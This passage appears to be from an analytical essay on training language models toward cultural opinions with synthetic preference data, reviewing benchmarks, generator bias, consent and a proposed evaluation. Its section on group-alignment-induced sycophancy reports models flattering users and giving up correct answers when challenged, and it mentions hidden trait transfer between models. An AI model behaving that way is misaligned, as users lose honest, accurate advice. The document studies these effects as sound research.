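The argument depends on behaviour and opinion being related. The researchers measured how similar each pair of US regions was in the adverts people saw and in their answers to Pew surveys. The correlation between the two similarities was 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender, so groups that see similar adverts tend to give similar survey answers. A model can't infer from these correlations which opinion goes with which advert, or what any individual thinks.

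The trained models scored higher than the originals on most tests. OpinionQA-XL compares a model's answers with those of the American public, and GlobalOpinionQA does the same for many countries. CultureNLI tests judgements about social norms, and CultureBank tests knowledge of customs.

| Test | Llama 2 13B | With ALPHA | Llama 2 70B | With ALPHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA-XL | 81.18 | 85.76 | 85.08 | 86.65 |
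| GlobalOpinionQA | 84.03 | 87.31 | 83.6 | 86.31 |
| CultureNLI, India | 61.73 | 66.44 | 68.90 | 73.67 |
| CultureBank, TikTok | 92.34 | 92.25 | 92.76 | 92.65 |

Surprisingly, American adverts helped with Indian norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this is because American audiences are diverse. But they also trained the models on ordinary chatbot conversations and another behavioural dataset, so the adverts may not account for all of the improvement. The CultureBank results are hard to trust, because several different models have exactly the same pair of scores. A model can also do well on similarity scores like GlobalOpinionQA's without tracking differences in opinion, as one of Cultural Palette's competitors did.

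The researchers tested the models on surveys from March to August 2023, a check worth copying because the original models' training data ended earlier, so those models could not have memorised the results. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 84.72 after further training, against 82.97 before. The improvement may partly come from more recent information in the added training data, since the researchers reserved only adverts from after June 2023 for testing.

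The main objection to this approach is that people don't always endorse what they do. A daughter may pay for a carer because she can't afford to leave her job, while believing that she ought to go home and look after her parents herself. Her spending would count in favour of carers, but her survey answer would count in favour of family duty. An assistant that learned only from her spending would mistake a choice forced by lack of money for one of her values.

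ALPHA's data reflect what people endorse even less directly, because they record who saw an advert. Advertisers choose their audiences, and adjusting for population does not remove the effect of that choice. If companies show adverts for carers mainly to middle-aged women, a model may learn the companies' assumptions about who looks after elderly parents.

People asked about their values may give an interviewer the respectable answer, so behaviour could be a useful check on surveys. Where the two disagree, a developer would have to find out why before deciding which one a preference pair should follow.

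### A test on new people and new topics

The pieces of a better test already exist in these studies, although no single study combines them. A version for Japan and Brazil could work like this:

1. **Set aside topics before generating any data.** If care for parents is one of them, no training pair may mention it. People in each country write 20 new questions on the reserved topics, including a few on which they expect almost everyone to agree.
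2. **Recruit 300 new people in each country.** None of them has contributed survey answers or ratings to the training data. They give their own view on each question before they see a model's answer, for instance from 1 ("she should certainly keep her job") to 5 ("she should certainly go home"). They answer separately for what they think most people in their country believe.
3. **Train four models for comparison.** For Japan, these are the untrained model, one trained on Japanese pairs, one trained on Brazilian pairs, and one trained on pairs for which the generator guessed the Japanese respondents' survey answers. Each answers every question 20 times in Japanese.
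4. **Mask the cues.** Editors remove names, places and local terms, and make the answers similar in length and tone. A classifier then tries to tell the Japanese and Brazilian models apart using only answers that give the same advice. If it does better than chance, the editors have missed something.
5. **Have people score the answers.** Native speakers who do not know which model wrote an answer place its advice on the same scale from 1 to 5, and count neutral answers and refusals separately.

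The average and the spread need separate scores. For $Q$ questions, these could be

$$E = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\left|\mu^M_i - \mu^H_i\right|, \qquad R = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{s^M_i}{s^H_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average position on question $i$, $s_i$ is the standard deviation, and $M$ and $H$ stand for the model and the humans. A perfect match would have an $E$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1.

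Suppose the Japanese participants average 3.4 on the question about the father, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the model trained on Japanese pairs averages 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The error of 0.1 is excellent, since two random halves of the human sample would typically differ by about 0.12. But the ratio of the standard deviations, $R$, is only 0.23, so the model gives nearly everyone the same moderate advice. That may be acceptable in an assistant that first asks the user about her own values, but the researchers couldn't claim that the model reproduces the range of Japanese opinion. Even if $R$ were 1, the model's answers could follow a different pattern from the participants', so the researchers should publish the full distributions too.

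The model trained on Japanese pairs must also have a lower $E$ for Japan than the model trained on Brazilian pairs, to show that the gain is specific to Japan. Its $E$ for Japan must be lower than that of the model trained on guessed answers, to show that the gain depends on real survey answers.

Four models answering 20 questions 20 times each produce 1,600 answers per country. At a minute per answer, one person could score them in about 27 hours.

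## Risks of synthetic cultural supervision

A model could match Japanese opinion closely on such a test and still do harm. It might flatter its users, or advise a woman to defer to a male colleague because most people in her country think she should. Some of these problems come from the generator and others from training, and a few would remain even if every synthetic preference were accurate.

### The generator's own defaults

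Even when a survey answer determines which response is preferred, a generator may write a more convincing response for the side it is biased towards. Zeng and colleagues warn of a bigger problem when a generator keeps expanding its own output, because this creates a "self-reinforcing loop" that pulls the data back towards dominant Western views, even if the original seeds were good.

They cite earlier work for this claim, and their own experiments give it only weak support. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with CultureSPA, in which a model writes and answers its own questions, the score fell from 34.75 to 30.18 on CulturalBench-Hard but rose from 77.12 to 78.69 on BLEnD. Both benchmarks test cultural knowledge, so neither result shows whether the model's values became more Western.

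A simple calculation shows when repeated rewriting would matter. Let $t_n$ be the share of examples that express a traditional view after $n$ rewritings. Each rewriting turns a traditional example into a secular one with probability $a$, and a secular one into a traditional one with probability $b$:

$$t_{n+1} = (1-a)\,t_n + b\,(1-t_n)$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $a$ is 0.05, $b$ is 0.01, and two countries start with 50% and 20% traditional examples. One rewriting reduces these shares only slightly, to 48% and 19.8%. After ten, they are 34.6% and 18.5%, and the gap between the countries has shrunk from 30 points to about 16. With more rewriting, both shares approach $b/(a+b)$, or about 17%, which depends only on the generator.

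PLURAL and CultureLLM largely avoid this drift because they rewrite only once or twice and keep the original survey answer as the target. A method that uses each batch of output as seeds for the next has no fixed target, so its developers would need to compare the examples with the original evidence after every round.

Generators also represent some people worse than others. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared four models with World Values Survey respondents in Egypt and the United States (cited in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chatbot research by Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026). They found that the models favoured Western answers however they were prompted, and did worst when simulating women, younger people, and people with less education or a lower social class. A generator that has to guess the preferences of a young Egyptian woman who left school early will probably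 rely heavily on its defaults.

### Whether several generators help

One common remedy is to use more than one generator. PLURAL's pipeline chooses at random between GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, partly to reduce the bias of any single model. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*) tested this idea on general data. They had language models write new answers to the questions in Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. In one version, a single Llama model wrote the new answers. In another, the questions were divided among four models from different developers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on each version and on the human answers.

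One of their measures is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Schaffelder and Gatt used the original Llama to calculate the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's answers. A low figure means that the answers stay within what the original model would have written anyway.

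They also had the fine-tuned models judge pairs of news summaries and measured self-preference, which is how much more a model favours Llama's summaries than those by other writers. Zero means no bias. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity of its answers | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| Answers by Llama alone | 1.26 | 0.193 |
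| Answers by four small models | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| Answers by people | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Using four generators instead of Llama alone helped only a little on both measures. It closed about 8% of the gap in perplexity between training on Llama's answers and training on human ones, and about 17% of the gap in self-preference. Higher perplexity is not always better, since garbled text would also raise it. More reassuringly, the models trained on four generators' answers predicted new human-written text better than those trained on Llama's alone.

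The most important finding for cultural data may be that source diversity affected the variety of wording more than the variety of meaning. Schaffelder and Gatt attribute the similar meanings partly to their use of general, English-language questions. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO and did not measure values. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate diversity from other differences between the generators, such as style.

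A mixture can cancel only the biases that its generators do not share. Suppose generator $i$ shifts the data towards secular values by $c + e_i$ points, where $c$ is common to all the generators and $e_i$ is its own deviation. The average shift from three generators is

$$c + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3}{3}$$

Deviations of +3, −1 and −2 would cancel, but $c$ stays the same no matter how many similar generators a developer adds. This seriously limits PLURAL, because its pairs are in English, and nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' 21 models leaned the same way in English.

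Survey answers are a better defence, as PLURAL's advantage over PersonaHub suggests, but they do not control how well each side is argued. People from each country could write some of the arguments. Others could rate how well both responses in a sample of pairs are argued, regardless of which they agree with. If the traditional side scored lower even when it was the preferred response, the developers would know that the generator was biased towards the other side.

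### Agreement as a side effect

Training towards a group's opinions could make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters people when it shouldn't. PLURAL gives some reason for concern because its preferred answer always follows the values of the person asking. The woman who would never join an unofficial strike is advised not to join one, and the model never learns from these pairs that good advice might challenge her. Ordinary human ratings may not catch the problem, since Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that users trust overly agreeable chatbots more and rate them higher.

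In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested for this side effect. They aligned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. The training data resembled PLURAL's. A language model rewrote questions from Pew surveys as messages a user might send, then wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. The preferred reply defended the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply defended another.

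The study compared three methods. The first left the model unchanged and added one line to the prompt naming the user's group. The other two trained a separate adapter for each group, one with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and the other with DPO on the pairs. This gave 4 × 13 × 3 = 156 combinations.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the models roughly 1,000 factual questions, sometimes with a hint from the user that pointed to the right or wrong answer. On another 1,000 questions, they challenged the models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models also responded to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An LLM judge rated how much each response validated the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account, and how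 indirect it was.

The experiment shows whether training a model for Republicans changes how it treats everyone. It cannot show whether the model flatters Republicans in particular, because the posts and questions did not state the user's group.

These are averages over the four models and 13 groups, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Matches the group's most common answer | Accuracy lost to misleading hints | Gives up a correct answer when challenged |
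|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | – |
| Group named in prompt | 41% | 4.1 points | 13.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 7.6 points | 13.7% |
| DPO | 47% | 5.1 points | 12.2% |

DPO matched the groups' opinions best, improving the match more than supervised fine-tuning did in 83% of comparisons. It also changed the models' manner much less. Supervised fine-tuning made every model more direct, by more than one point on a five-point scale, and made most of them less validating. One likely reason is that the training replies all take a firm side. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate that bluntness. DPO trains it on the difference between two responses, and because both are blunt, the bluntness largely cancels out, as do local words that appear in both.

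Zhao and colleagues found that changes in sycophancy depended on the group and often went in opposite directions, with no general rise in flattery. After DPO, models trained for Democrats validated the forum authors more than models trained for Republicans did, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. But when challenged, the Democratic models gave up a correct answer on about 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the Republican models. Averaging all the measures into one sycophancy score would hide many of these changes. Across all 156 combinations, the average size of the individual changes was about twice the size of the combined score.

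Some of the apparent changes in sycophancy may be changes of opinion. In one post, a father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The Democratic version of Llama called him "concerned and involved" but questioned his decision, while the Republican version agreed with him in a cooler tone. The judge gave the first response 3 out of 5 for validation and the second 1. The most similar training question was about whether society encourages girls enough, and the two groups' most common answers differed. The replies may therefore reflect what the models learned about girls' opportunities, not just a change in sycophancy.

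Training also worked better for some groups than others, even with the same number of examples. The match with the most common answer rose from 40% to 53% for Democrats, but only from 35% to 42% for Republicans. If something similar happens with countries, an equal number of pairs from India and Brazil would not guarantee equal results.

The study has important limits because the researchers trained each adapter only once, used only American groups, and removed disagreement within each group by keeping its most common answer. Nobody appears to have run the same tests on country models trained with PLURAL, although the questions would be easy to add to its evaluation. If such models became too agreeable, developers could add pairs in which the preferred response respects a person's values but corrects a factual mistake or points out a drawback the person has missed.

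### When accurate data teach harmful norms

Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not impose their own values on PLURAL. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to jobs than women, the pipeline generates data that justify those views. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to other researchers to decide what to do with such data.

Because DPO can amplify majority views, these opinions could become more common in the model's answers than in the population. Suppose that 75% of a country's men and 45% of its women think men should have more right to jobs than women, so 60% of adults agree. In the idealised case with $\beta = 0.1$, about 98% of the model's answers would take the majority's side. If a woman asked whether to compete with a man for a promotion, the model would nearly always advise her not to, although most women in her country disagree with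 the majority view.

PLURAL's models showed almost no average change on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest as "one plausible explanation" that the training conflicted with safety norms the model had already learned. Too few survey questions about gender, or a mismatch between the survey's respondents and GLOBE's managers, could have had the same effect. The conjecture also does not explain why the models moved further from their target countries on humane orientation, where one might expect safety training to resist change too.

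Researchers could test this conjecture by checking the trained model on new pairs about gender. If the model assigned a higher relative probability to the responses each country preferred, but still wrote egalitarian answers, it would have learned the preference without using it in its answers. A more direct test would be to repeat the experiment on a version of the model without safety training. If gender egalitarianism then moved as much as the other dimensions, the conjecture would look much stronger.

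Even if safety training explains the result, developers still have to decide whether a model should reproduce such views. One argument for reproducing them is that developers have no special authority to correct a country's morals. Their idea of a harmful view may depend heavily on where they live, and a filter might remove a preference for modest dress or arranged marriage along with support for bribery. Filtering can also make countries look more alike than they are, for example if it removes 2% of the pairs from one country and 15% from another. People who want to study or challenge discrimination also need accurate data on how many people support it.

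This argument supports keeping the pairs much more strongly than it supports training an assistant on all of them. A journalist who asks how many people in a country think men should get priority for jobs needs the true figure, but an employer who asks for help writing a hiring policy is making a decision about other people. A respondent who tells an interviewer that bribery is justifiable has not asked for an assistant that would help officials take bribes.

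The case for universal limits is that a majority cannot consent on behalf of the people its norms harm. Women who lose jobs under a discriminatory policy belong to the culture too, and anyone who calls the policy "the culture's values" sides with those who benefit from it. The same applies to a daughter whose family expects her to give up school to care for a grandparent. Such limits would have to be narrow to be credible, perhaps covering violence, coercion and the denial of basic rights. Someone would still have to define them, and people already disagree about what counts as coercion within a family.

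A third possibility is to let users choose the values the assistant applies. This respects a woman whether she rejects or shares her country's majority view. It also reduces the risk of stereotyping, because the model would not have to infer her values from her nationality. But the choice protects only the person who makes it. An employer could select traditional values, and his female applicants would have no say. Most people may also never change the settings, so the developer's default would still matter. Ghosh and colleagues also note that people who choose their own perspectives may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable.

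I think who bears the consequences is a better guide than any one of these principles. If a woman has decided to quit her job to care for her father, an assistant can help her on her own terms, perhaps after checking that she knows what she would lose. If her brother asks how to pressure her into quitting, his culture's approval is not a good enough reason to help. The distinction won't always be this clear, because many family decisions affect several people.

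Developers could keep all the pairs but label those that endorse harm to others. Researchers could then study the full set, and a company could exclude the labeled pairs from training and report how many it removed for each country. The company would also need to retest the model's safeguards after cultural training, because Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning on either human or synthetic data can weaken them.

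### Traits that spread to other topics

A model may learn more from preference data than its developers intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a hidden preference for owls to another model through lists of numbers. If preferences can spread this way, political opinions common in a country might reach a model through people's choices between answers about recipes or travel.

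Researchers at Stanford described a small experiment in a forum post that looked for this effect. They used neutral conversations from PRISM, excluding those in which participants had been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. For each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico), they made about 600 pairs from the responses that participants rated highest and lowest. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each country's pairs.

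They found no reliable transfer of opinions. On survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, they compared each model's match with its own country and its average match with the other three. A positive difference would suggest transfer:

| Training country | Advantage for its own country |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| Britain | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Their signs are not evidence of transfer either, because all four models matched American and British opinion better than Chilean and Mexican opinion. A model that had learned nothing about its participants' countries would show much the same pattern. Comparing different models on the same country is fairer, and the British-trained model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean-trained model did.

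On neutral prompts, the two models differed reliably in only three of 22 features, and all three differences were small. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model asked more questions. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, since 150 of the 290 texts came from the American model.

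The researchers also reported an overall difference in style of 0.147, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but much of this could be chance. For each feature, they sorted about 145 texts per model into 50 bins, and two samples of that size from the same model would also fill the bins differently. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a value around 0.1 for a feature whose values are spread evenly across the bins. Training two American models with different random seeds would have given a proper baseline.

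This null result is modestly reassuring about neutral human preferences, but it is weak evidence about larger models or datasets. Each of PLURAL's country models trained on more than 17,000 pairs rather than about 600, and those pairs are full of explicit values. Zhao and colleagues found that training on opinions changed how often models gave up correct answers to factual questions, so such training can affect unrelated behaviour. In that case, the training spread a way of responding to pressure, but not necessarily any particular opinion.

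Unwanted transfer is also harder to identify when the data is value-laden. A model trained on pairs about ageing parents should probably apply that training to a question about a sick aunt, but it should not treat a daughter's wish to look after her father as a sign that she wants advice against women in politics. Researchers could train a model on questions about family alone and measure how its answers on politics, religion and work change. They could then compare those changes with how strongly real respondents' views on these subjects correlate with their views on family. If the connection is stronger in the model than among respondents, training has added a stereotype that the survey answers did not contain.

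### Simulated consultation and consent

A developer with synthetic preferences for 92 countries may see little reason to ask anyone in those countries how an assistant should behave. The usual objection to synthetic preferences is that simulated people are inaccurate, and plenty of evidence supports it. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Shi and Haupt in which models simulated the views of 277 professional philosophers. The simulated philosophers tended to agree with each other on subjects where the real ones are divided.

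Even an accurate simulation of a community would not replace consulting its members. A government that replaced an election with a perfect prediction of every adult's vote would have no mandate, because voters would have lost the power to decide. Consultation about an assistant also lets people ask who will profit from it, object to the questions, change their minds after talking to one another, or refuse to take part. A simulated community can produce text that sounds like a refusal, but nobody loses anything when the developer ignores it.

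Real survey answers do not give a model the authority to speak for a group either. The people whose answers are used in PLURAL took part in social research between 2017 and 2022, and few could have expected their answers to help train a chatbot. Using anonymous answers this way may be lawful and fairly harmless to the individuals, but claiming to speak for a group needs more support than using its data for research. Someone who agreed to answer an interviewer's question about parents and children did not authorise a company to present a model's advice as the Malaysian view.

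How a product presents its advice can make this problem worse. Ghosh and colleagues propose chatbots that show several personas with different views side by side, and warn that the plurality must be "substantive rather than theatrical". They cite Song and colleagues, who found that several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. Five invented villagers who all recommend the same thing could therefore be more persuasive than a single assistant, even though one model wrote all their lines. Ghosh and colleagues also ask who would write value documents for different cultures, and what would qualify them.

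The best reply to concerns about consent is that most communities have no say now. A developer that decides against using a synthetic dataset rarely consults communities instead. It usually releases the model with its existing values, chosen by the developer's staff and a small group of paid raters. Ghosh and colleagues cite figures showing that 89% of the raters behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had a university education and nearly half were aged 25 to 34. For Zimbabweans, a dataset based on a representative survey of Zimbabweans is an improvement on this, even though nobody asked their permission.

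Real consultation can also exclude people. The leaders who speak for a community may be older men, and a young woman's anonymous survey answer may be the only record of her disagreement. A developer who replaced the survey with a meeting of elders could gain authority with them but lose her view.

These replies justify using synthetic data where developers would otherwise have no local evidence, but they don't justify calling the result consultation or stopping there. The main danger is that cheap simulation removes the pressure to do better, so a temporary substitute becomes permanent. Developers could reduce this danger by describing the data as provisional and setting a date for people in each country to review it. The reviewers would need the power to change or reject the data, including the questions, and some should come from groups that local leaders tend to overlook.

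A first review need not be expensive. Paying 50 reviewers in each of PLURAL's 20 countries at PRISM's rates would cost about £10,500. Finding reviewers in countries such as Zimbabwe would probably require help from local universities or community organisations rather than another crowdwork platform.
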